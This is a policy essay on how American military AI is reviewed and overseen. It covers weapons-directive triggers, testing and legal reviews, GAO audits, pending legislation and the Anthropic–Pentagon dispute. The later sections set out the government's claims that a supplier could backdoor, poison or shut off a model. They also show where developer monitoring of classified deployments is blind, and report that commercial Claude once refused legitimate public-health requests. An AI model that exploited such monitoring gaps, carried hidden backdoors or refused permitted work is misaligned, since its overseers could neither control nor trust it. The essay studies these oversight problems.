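Suppose a language model on a Secret network reads intelligence reports and gives an officer a ranked list of 20 buildings to strike. Officials could say that the directive does not apply because the model is not a weapon system. The model fires nothing, and the same software may also write briefing papers. A critic could answer that a targeting tool is part of the weapon used to strike the buildings on its list, especially if other software sends the coordinates directly to that weapon.

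Even if the critic wins that argument, the model would probably not need a senior review. The directive explicitly classes a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it cues potential targets to operators or prioritizes selected targets, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The model fits that description as long as the officer chooses from the list. Its owners would have to meet the directive's testing and training requirements, but no under secretary would have to approve it.

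The critic might then cite the directive's definition of "target selection", the identification of a target for engagement. If the model identifies 20 buildings and the officer approves them all within a minute, it is debatable whether the officer has selected anything. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. But it mentions cueing by name, so this argument would be hard to win.

The line is clearer when an officer approves a class of targets instead of particular ones. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, but a tank model is not such a group. If the officer orders attacks on any launcher of a certain make, and software finds and strikes individual launchers, the weapon is autonomous and the trigger for review applies. A unit could cross this line by changing only its procedure, with the same software and missiles. The directive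 makes combatant commanders responsible for getting approval first, so a commander who wants faster strikes must also notice that the faster procedure needs a review.

The Biden White House's 2024 framework had a broader trigger, which applied whether or not a system was a weapon. It covered "high-impact" uses, mainly those in which an AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks to national security, rights or safety. For these uses, an agency had to follow minimum practices, including a written assessment of risks and benefits, realistic tests, operator training, human oversight and continued monitoring. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing for a particular system, for instance if following it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

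The list of 20 buildings might well have qualified as high-impact, but the agency would have decided what counted as a "principal basis". A targeting office could have said that its officers relied on imagery and used the model only as a cross-check. This trigger has almost certainly lapsed with the rest of the framework.

### Updates, new data and gradual changes of use

Models keep changing after a review, and a new version may rank targets differently even though its users see the same screen. Under Directive 3000.09, a new version should be compared with the one that the senior officials approved, not with last month's, so small changes ought to be counted together. But someone has to keep making that comparison. Suppose that each monthly update changes the ranking of a random 3% of targets. Hardly anyone would call one update substantial, yet after a year about 31% of the targets would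 have changed rank at least once (1 − 0.97¹²). A semi-autonomous system never had a senior review, so it has no approved version to compare against.

The directive's testing rules are broader. After a weapon's initial operational tests, later changes must go through appropriate further testing, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require more testing. These rules could catch a faulty update, but they do not require the three senior officials to review the weapon again.

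A new data connection is easier to overlook. For weapons that go through the senior review, the directive requires monitoring of changes in data inputs, but it does not list new data among the changes that call for another review. A model that summarises maintenance reports can become a surveillance tool, without being altered, once someone connects it to purchased phone location data. An administrator may have to approve the connection, but probably for cybersecurity reasons.

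A gradual change in how a model is used may leave no record that anyone would think to check. A targeting staff might first ask a model to summarise reports, later ask which sites look most active, and eventually ask for a prioritised list of targets. Nobody installs anything or signs a new contract, and no single request marks the point at which the model became a targeting tool.

A log of the AI models used in military operations would let a cleared overseer see every change of version. The Pentagon already requires similar records for software development, though not for operational use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules, in force since 8 September 2026, under which development teams must record the AI models and versions they use to generate or test software. A person must also approve AI-made changes to functions critical to safety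 or security.

For counter-drone weapons, the department has made repeat reviews harder to start. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo that bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation, and if an approving office has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. The memo also exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, which gives programme managers a reason to label systems as non-weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected memo was issued in November, so some details may have changed.

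The memo has a good argument behind it, since slow approvals endanger troops under drone attack and a second review of an unchanged system is mostly waste. But its deadlines and signatures put pressure on officials who delay or refuse, and ExecutiveGov mentions no similar demand on officials who approve too readily.

### Talon Anvil and the self-defence label

During the American air war against the Islamic State, the number of checks a strike went through depended on how it was labelled. Dave Philipps, a New York Times reporter, described the ordinary procedure on the American radio programme Fresh Air, in *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. A team had to watch a target for a certain time to look for civilians. A commander then decided whether the strike met the rules, sometimes with a lawyer beside them. The process could take minutes or weeks.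 But if American troops or their allies were in imminent danger, a unit could claim self-defence and call in aircraft without those steps.

Talon Anvil was a secret strike cell of perhaps 20 people, most of them from Delta Force, the Army's elite commando unit. They picked targets from screens in offices in Iraq and later Syria. According to Philipps, they thought the commander in charge of approvals said "no" or "wait" too often, so they began to call the vast majority of their strikes self-defence. Some of those strikes hit people who were far behind the front line and had only a tenuous connection to supplying the enemy.

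The best-known figure comes from The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians in Syria* (2021). By late 2018, Task Force 9, the wider special operations unit in charge of ground operations in Syria, was claiming self-defence for about 80% of the airstrikes it called in, although its soldiers usually stayed well behind the front. The newspaper does not give the number of strikes behind this percentage or identify who calculated it.

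Many people who worked with the cell objected. Philipps told Fresh Air that some pilots refused to drop bombs and that intelligence analysts argued with the cell by secure phone. CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. They alleged that the unit knew civilians would die in about ten strikes, according to a former task force officer who spoke to The New York Times. The officer said the inspector general's top-secret report found all of those strikes legal. Larry Lewis, a specialist hired by the Pentagon to study civilian casualties, found that the casualty rate in Syria rose every year and reached about ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. His comparison is alarming but does not prove that the self-defence claims were false.

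Investigators looked most closely at bombs that Task Force 9 called in on 18 March 2019 on a camp near the Syrian town of Baghuz. The strike log recorded the bombing as self-defence. An initial military assessment put the dead at about 70. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, reported a possible war crime and told his command that the unit appeared to be adding details to the log that would justify the self-defence label. High-definition drone video showed women and children, as well as two or three men with rifles who, according to the newspaper, did not appear to be fighting.

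Central Command, which oversaw the air war, called the strikes legitimate self-defence in a statement reproduced with critical notes in Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021). It said allied Syrian forces were under heavy fire, had asked for help and had reported the area clear of civilians. The task force's own drone had only standard-definition video, and its strike cell did not know that a drone with better video was also overhead. The command acknowledged at least four civilian deaths and could not determine whether more than 60 other casualties were civilians. Its investigation recommended high-definition video for similar strikes. Just Security notes that this recommendation implies a stricter check was feasible even for self-defence.

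General Michael Garrett reached the same legal conclusion in U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022). His 20-person team examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. He found that the ground commander had acted reasonably on the information available and that nobody had intended to conceal anything, though several levels of command had failed to follow reporting policy. Human Rights Watch criticised "an overly elastic definition of combatants" and asked for the full review. Garrett examined only that day's strikes, so he did not settle whether the task force had used the label properly in previous years.

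Wes Bryant, who used to direct air strikes for American special operations forces, answers that broader charge in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He writes that the American rules allow self-defence against an imminent attack on allies as well as on American troops. The rules set no maximum distance, and gun trucks on their way to attack may still be miles away. He rejects the newspaper's claim that a car driving miles from friendly forces could be a target, saying this was true only if intelligence tied its occupants to hostile intent. He adds that every strike had to meet the same legal criteria, and that the procedures for planned strikes were too slow for forces already in a fight.

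If Bryant is right, most of the 80% may have been correct uses of a broad category. In that case, the rules themselves let most of the unit's strikes bypass the slower checks, so the checks that people counted on to protect civilians covered only a minority of strikes. Speed probably increased the harm to civilians even when the label was accurate. CBS News reported on a Pentagon-sponsored study by RAND, a research institute, of the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa. Its researchers thought that the partnership with Syrian forces had probably increased civilian harm, partly because the coalition carried out self-defence strikes for them on a shortened timeline. An investigator would need the logs and video of a large sample of strikes to tell correct labels from false ones, and only people with access to the unit's secrets could see that material.

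### Triggers that leave less to judgement

Policymakers can base a review trigger on the purpose of an act, the type of system, a countable fact or a date. The table starts with the design that leaves the most discretion.

| Basis of the trigger | Example | What someone must judge | How a unit might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Review any use of a model to choose targets | What the users are trying to do | Describe the work as research or a cross-check |
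| System type | Review autonomous weapons | Whether the system fits the definition | Keep a nominal human decision, or call it planning software |
| Countable fact | Review any model connected to a weapons network | Very little, once the rule lists the networks | Move the output across by hand |
| Date | End each approval after 90 days unless a review renews it | Almost nothing | Let the date pass, or hold an empty review |

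A trigger based on purpose most closely matches the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and only this design would distinguish a model that plans strikes from one that plans deliveries on the same network. It also relies most on users' own accounts of what they do. A trigger based on connections is easier to verify. If network administrators keep a list of connected systems, a cleared overseer can compare it with the list of reviews, and any connected system without a review is a breach. But this trigger would require many pointless reviews, for example of software that orders spare parts for missiles, and it would miss cases where an officer reads a model's target list aloud over the phone.

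Fixed review dates work best for gradual change, because a review falls due even if nobody notices the change. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a date was met. Anyone could see that early September had passed without a published revision of Directive 3000.09, though not whether officials had finished one in private. If a programme's existence is secret, only people with access would know that a date had passed. Frequent deadlines may turn reviews into routine paperwork, and even a 90-day cycle could miss two or three model updates.

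Policymakers could also require a review when a unit uses a label such as self-defence too often. For example, a lawyer from outside the unit, with full access, could be required to examine its strikes whenever it claimed self-defence for more than half of them in a month. Task Force 9, at 80%, would have met that condition whether or not any single claim was false, and without anyone in the unit having to admit to stretching the rules. The lawyer would also review some units that really were under constant attack, which seems acceptable. A similar rule could cover the exemptions that a service records under Directive 3000.09, or the waivers that the Deputy Secretary grants. The lawyer would still need an independent count of the strikes, perhaps from the aircrews' own records, because a unit that keeps the only log can lower its share of self-defence claims by leaving some of those strikes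 out.

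## What happens in a review, and who checks that it took place

Once someone has recognised that a review is due, its value depends on what the reviewers see, who decides and who can read the result. American military AI may go through three kinds of review besides the senior approvals under Directive 3000.09:

| Review | What goes in | Who decides | What record results | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
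| Legal review of a weapon | The weapon's design, intended use and test results | Lawyers of the service that wants the weapon | A written legal opinion | The programme and its lawyers; seldom the public |
| Operational testing | Trials with ordinary troops in realistic conditions | The service's test agency, with the Pentagon's chief tester judging major programmes | A test report | Senior officials and Congress's defence committees; the public sees an unclassified annual report |
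| Responsible-AI assessment | The project team's account of its data, risks, tests and monitoring plans | The service, agency or command that runs the project | Varies from one organisation to the next | Whoever that organisation shows it to |

Officials can complete all three without deciding whether a particular unit may use a model for a particular purpose, which is what most prohibited-use lists cover.

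### Legal review of new weapons

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds the United Kingdom. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974.

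The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* gives American reviewers three main questions. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury? Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate? Does it belong to a class that a specific rule bans, such as lasers designed to blind? One public review is a 1990 memorandum by W. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, on open-tip ammunition for snipers. Parks discussed why snipers wanted the bullet, what wounds it caused and what the treaties prohibited, and concluded that they could lawfully use it.

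A model that ranks buildings as targets would probably pass review, because it does not injure anyone by design, no treaty bans it, and officers can use it against lawful targets. Reviewers examine the weapon as a type, in its intended use, and leave the lawfulness of each strike to the commander and the lawyer on duty. Their opinion can be correct even if a unit later uses the model to strike the wrong people. If officials class the model as planning software, reviewers may never receive it.

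For software that chooses its own targets, whether the weapon is indiscriminate becomes partly a statistical question. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one truck in 50 for a missile launcher in the desert, and one in five in a city. The answer then depends on where the service means to use the drone, and the lawyer needs error rates for those places. Those rates usually have to come from the engineers and managers whose project is under review.

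Article 36 does not specify who must conduct the review or how it should be recorded, and it does not require states to publish anything. An outsider who hears nothing about a system's legal review cannot tell whether lawyers approved the system, are still reviewing it or never saw it.

### Operational testing

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because many lawmakers did not trust the services to evaluate weapons they wanted to buy. The director, a civilian confirmed by the Senate, reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. For programmes on the office's oversight list, the director approves the test plan, and the service's own testers then try the system with ordinary troops. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full-rate production until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the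 system is effective and suitable for combat.

That rule suits tanks better than software. An army can test a few tanks before it decides to buy hundreds, but a language model needs no production run, so an administrator can give it to every user on a network in an afternoon. The Pentagon also has a faster route for buying software, called the "software acquisition pathway". Programmes on that route do not count as major programmes, whatever they cost, unless a senior acquisition official directs otherwise. The testing office can still choose to oversee them if it has the staff.

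The Pentagon's testing office has lost much of its staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports what the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found there. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, with a single senior executive, and its contractor support ended within seven days. By February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on the "middle tier", a pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding. The office's own staff warned that the services could use such pathways to avoid legally required tests. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

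Hegseth argued that the office's work was redundant, and his memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The services run most of the tests and still have their own test agencies, but those agencies belong to the organisations that want the systems. The director's office is there to tell Congress when a test has been too easy, and it will presumably do so less often with a quarter of its former civilian posts.

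The testing policies also fit AI poorly. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports GAO's finding that the policies omit several practices of leading technology companies, including involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Because models change so often, the results of a single large test before fielding would soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

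### Responsible-AI assessment

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) traces its development. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020, and in May 2021 a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary set out six "tenets": governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, the development and purchase of those systems, validation of requirements, cooperation with others, and workforce training. A 2022 plan called the Pathway divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

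The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) provides guidance, and the services, agencies and commands, which the Pentagon calls components, carry it out. Organisations therefore largely assess their own projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction. A team that ignores them probably isn't breaking a binding rule, though it may disappoint its superiors.

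The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. GAO notes that Hegseth's January strategy extended its demand for models without suppliers' usage limits to Responsible AI. An assessor who followed that instruction might have to count a supplier's prohibition as a defect.

Britain's written procedures are firmer than the American ones. *JSP 936* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, requires each defence organisation to have a named senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess and record ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need more senior approval. An auditor with clearance can therefore ask the named officer for a system's assessments. The public can read the directive but not the assessments, so outsiders see little difference from the American system.

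The American software acquisition pathway does not require a separate document on human oversight. The Pentagon's 2020 instruction requires teams to write several documents, including a statement of users' needs, an agreement with those users, an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a regular assessment of the software's value. A careful team could describe human oversight in several of these. But an official could confirm that every required document was on file and still not know who must approve the model's output, or how long that person has to do so. Hegseth made this pathway the preferred route for software in March 2025, so the gap could affect many AI projects. An easy fix would be to require a page on human oversight, signed by a named official.

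### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's auditors can see material that the public cannot, so their October report offers a rare view of how projects apply the tenets. They asked ten components, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials told GAO the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

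Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. This is partly good news, because an assessment is meant to find risks. The four offices that found none may have had harmless projects, or they may not have looked carefully.

Four respondents reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. KJZZ's account could suggest that these projects conflicted with the guidelines. EconoTimes, however, describes the answer as meaning that no requirement matched the tenets. In that case, the projects might have been safe, but a tester who checks a system against its requirements would have no reason to check for the tenets.

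Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, and three did not know. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these answers may have been premature. Every component had taken at least one step on governance, and nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

These figures can't be extended to the whole department, as GAO cautioned. Even in a random sample of ten projects from a large pool, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The auditors did not claim to have a random sample, so even that range may be too narrow. The answers also came from officials describing their own projects. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy and the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, so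 it doesn't cover those deployments.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises the full report, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team on a Secret network would have to do without them, or fill in the forms on an unclassified network and leave out anything secret. The Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms, so even an assessor with every clearance could be unable to find out how such a model was trained.

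It is also unclear how much classified work the department's central count includes. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities excluded classified ones. If the figure of 378 still omits some, even the office that coordinates the reviews has no complete list of activities to check the reviews against.

The department authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled by February 2026. With 378 reported uses, that is 126 per person. The division does not have to assess every project itself, but three people could hardly check whether the components had done so. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

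The working council where components share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO they had difficulties during that period that collaboration could have eased. The council has no charter that sets how often it must meet.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. But CDAO officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the department had implemented neither recommendation by 22 October.

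The restructuring may weaken the office's independence too. Until August 2025 the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. It now belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main task is to get new technology to the troops quickly. The arrangement makes some sense because officials there know the projects well, but a reviewer who wants to delay a project must now persuade the under secretary.

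GAO's audit lasted from September 2024 to October 2026. In that time, the department replaced its AI strategy and moved the office the auditors were studying. An outside audit that takes this long can reveal that a council stopped meeting, but it would be far too slow to stop a harmful deployment.

### The secret legal review of the President's Surveillance Program

The American government's warrantless surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had scheduled legal reviews. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept certain international communications without court orders. He had to renew the authorisation about every 45 days, and each time the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, was supposed to certify its "form and legality". That works out at roughly 20 certifications by March 2004. Five inspectors general later reconstructed these events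 in the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

Ashcroft relied on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding. The White House decided who in the department could have access to the programme, and until May 2003 it admitted only one lawyer from that office, John Yoo. His superior, Jay Bybee, had no access and told the inspectors that he had not known of Yoo's work on it. Outside the FBI, the only other Justice Department officials with access in that period were Ashcroft and James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy.

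Ashcroft certified the first authorisation on the day he was told about the programme. Yoo issued his first opinion specifically on it about four weeks later, on 2 November, so the surveillance started before anyone had written a full legal justification for it.

Yoo argued that FISA, the 1978 law that requires court orders for intelligence wiretaps, could not restrict the President's power to protect national security in this way. According to the inspectors, he did not discuss *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court's leading decision on presidents who act against the will of Congress. He also left out a section of FISA that allows surveillance without court orders for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit for it. The office normally had a second lawyer check its work, and a colleague checking this opinion would very probably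 have raised both points.

The NSA's lawyers knew what the agency was doing but could not check the legal argument for it. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, writes in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that before he arrived, even they were not allowed to see the department's analysis. John Yoo had written that analysis, and his successors discovered that he had not described all of the activities accurately.

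Patrick Philbin, who took over the programme's legal work after Yoo left, compared the opinions with what the NSA was doing and found that some activities did not match Yoo's description. Goldsmith was given access to the programme and agreed that the analysis had serious flaws. By early March 2004 the two had told the White House that they could not find legal support for parts of the programme. Ashcroft was seriously ill in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was exercising his powers. Comey refused to certify the next renewal.

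On the evening of 10 March, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature. Ashcroft refused as well. Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Attorney General. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Within about a week Bush agreed to modify some of the activities and stop others. In May Goldsmith completed a new opinion, which defended the remaining programme mainly by arguing that Congress had authorised military force against those responsible for the attacks.

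The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer, Yoo, for the first assessment. He concluded that the lack of any check on Yoo's work contributed to an analysis that was, at the least, factually flawed. Yoo declined to speak to the inspectors but defended the programme in the Wall Street Journal in 2009, arguing that FISA was too slow for pursuing terrorists. The White House also understandably feared leaks in the months after the attacks, but the programme needed many analysts and technicians, so two or three more lawyers would have added little to the risk.

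The review formally took place about every 45 days. The procedure required a signature and Ashcroft supplied it, so an auditor who counted certifications would have found them all in order. If any competent lawyer with the full facts has an even chance of noticing a particular error, at least one of three lawyers working independently would catch it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). A single lawyer who misses it the first time will probably miss it at every renewal, because he is rereading his own reasoning. Fixed review dates therefore do little to catch an error in the original opinion unless someone new examines it.

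New lawyers in 2004 could disagree effectively because they had access to the opinions and to the facts about the surveillance, and could withhold a signature the White House wanted. This was barely enough, since Bush went ahead without the signature until the threat of resignations made him reconsider. The public did not learn of the programme until The New York Times reported it in December 2005. Before then, an outsider could not have distinguished the certifications that rested on Yoo's opinions from one that several lawyers had argued over for months.

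A military lawyer who reviews a targeting model on a secret network could easily be in the same position as the NSA's lawyers or Ashcroft, with a deadline and a summary from the programme office. To disagree for good reasons, the lawyer would need the test results, a sample of the model's outputs, and any earlier legal opinions. A second lawyer from outside the programme should see the same material, and if the two disagree, their written views should go to someone who does not depend on the programme's success. An auditor could then check whether the second lawyer had access to the material, which is more informative than checking for a signature.

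### The Senate committee's bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, would write the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association. But if the final text keeps the directive's definitions and exemptions, a model that only proposes targets would still not need senior approval.

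The draft would also require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". With these records, overseers could answer many of the questions about intent and human judgement that they cannot answer now. An investigator could see which 20 buildings a system had proposed, from what data, and how soon an officer had approved them. The "logic" would be harder to record for a language model, because the reasons in its output may not be what produced the ranking. The inputs, outputs and times would be more reliable evidence.

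A third provision would create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a model misidentified a school as a barracks and an officer noticed in time, the case would go into the repository even though nobody was hurt. Reviewers of the next version could then check for the same mistake, but only if they had access to the entries, and most entries about secret systems would presumably be secret too.

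Democratic senators drafted most of the framework, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the bill. The framework also bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it does not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The framework's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. It keeps the directive's standard for human judgment, which the Arms Control Association notes has lacked a clear definition. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

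The bill would make the testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. That would be demanding even for an office with 126 civilian posts. Unless Congress also restores the staff and funding, the office might have to rely on the services' own reports, and the new duty would then produce more paperwork than testing.

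None of this appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. The committee voted 18–9 in June to advance the bill (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*), but a procedural vote to open debate in the full Senate fell short at 50–46 on 14 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* attributes the Democrats' opposition to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, so the vote doesn't show that senators rejected the AI provisions. The House passed its version 219–206 on 22 July. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House's version with the Senate committee's. A later budget summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, still cites the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

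The two chambers must agree on one text before the President can sign it. Of the three provisions, the incident repository probably has the best chance of surviving, because the House version includes a similar programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department.

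## What the AI supplier can see on a classified network

After a review approves a model, someone still has to monitor its use. On ordinary commercial accounts, the developer does much of this monitoring. Its software scans requests, and its staff can investigate a suspicious account and close it. On a classified network, what the developer can see depends on who runs the servers, who keeps the logs of requests and answers, and which of its employees have clearances. In 2026 Anthropic told the courts that it could see almost nothing of how the military used Claude, its main model, while OpenAI told the public that it could independently check whether its limits were being followed. Each company's account served its interests, since Anthropic was fighting a claim that it might sabotage military systems and OpenAI was defending an unpopular contract.

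### A request's route through an integrator's platform

Claude is the best-documented case. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it through Palantir since November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 2026). Palantir is an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own military platform and stands between the developer and the user. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that can, for example, analyse Top Secret documents.

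Suppose an intelligence officer on a Secret network asks such a platform which vehicles left a depot overnight. What Anthropic can see of this comes from the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have published the rules for the other logs, so the rest of this route is an inference from how such platforms generally work:

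1. The officer signs in, and the military network records the account and the time. The command's administrators and security staff can read that record. Anthropic receives nothing.
2. The platform gathers reports that the officer has permission to see, adds standing instructions and combines everything into a prompt. Its log can show the question, the sources and the operation the officer was working on. The military controls this log, though the integrator's cleared engineers probably need to read parts of it to fix faults. Anthropic cannot view the prompt.
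3. A cloud company's servers pass the prompt to the model. The cloud company has to measure usage for billing and maintenance but has no need to keep the text. Anthropic might learn the total volume from its invoices.
4. Claude Gov produces an answer, and a monitoring program records a risk score for the prompt. The program cannot block the request or change the answer. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the court's order does not identify who does.
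5. The answer returns to the platform, which may display it as text or mark the vehicles on a map. If the officer reads it out at a planning meeting, only the people in the room know what they did with it.

The integrator's platform holds the records that best explain what the officer was doing. Anthropic's monitoring program analyzes only the prompt, and the company cannot even read the results.

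The commercial version of Claude has stronger protection, because its monitoring can sometimes intervene while a request is in progress. For Claude Gov, Anthropic relies mainly on the model's training, which is part of the model wherever it runs, and on a usage policy that the platform partners accept. By January 2026 that policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. According to the District Court's order, it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which settles a disagreement among earlier accounts. But the court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

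Customers are more likely to tell Anthropic that Claude refused legitimate work than that it helped with a forbidden request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. But a user who gets a useful answer to a forbidden request has no reason to tell the developer. A company that adjusts its model based on customer feedback will therefore hear many arguments for fewer refusals and hardly any for more.

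### Three ways to deploy a model

A developer may run the model itself on a classified cloud, supply it for an integrator's platform, or hand over the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The table compares what each arrangement makes possible for the developer, though a particular contract could allow less.

| | Developer-run cloud | Integrator's platform | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
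| Example | OpenAI's deployment, as the company describes it | Claude in Palantir's software | A downloadable model on the military's own servers |
| Who holds prompts and answers | The military, and the developer's cleared staff if the contract lets them | The military and the integrator | The military |
| What the developer learns | Possibly the text of suspicious requests | Complaints, and perhaps the volume of use | Only what the military tells it |
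| How the developer can change safeguards | By updating the filters around the model | By supplying a new model, which the military tests first | By releasing a new version, which the military can ignore |
| Whether the developer can switch the model off | Probably | Not in Anthropic's case | No |

Anthropic's position is much closer to a handover of weights than to a developer-run cloud. The court found that Anthropic's role in deployment was limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model and change what it refuses to do, so a full handover gives the developer the least assurance. Militaries still have a good reason to want a handover, because a model on their own servers keeps working if the supplier goes bankrupt, changes its policy or loses its connection.

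### Anthropic's declarations and the government's answer

The evidence on Claude came out because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, justified the designation in a memorandum of 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

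Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a sworn declaration that once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The model does not degrade or change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and must train a complete replacement to change it. Before each replacement goes into use, cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security. They also give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests.

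In April, Anthropic repeated to a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) put it, and no visibility once the Pentagon had deployed the model. The Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) describes the 96-page filing.

The government's answer changed within a week. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. At a hearing that week a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the worry was that Anthropic would manipulate the software so that it did not work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain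 risk’ Anthropic*. By the summer the government was arguing that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

Judge Rita Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence on access as undisputed and ruled largely for the company. She noted that many suppliers of military software could hide something in an update, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Washington appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another statute in September and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

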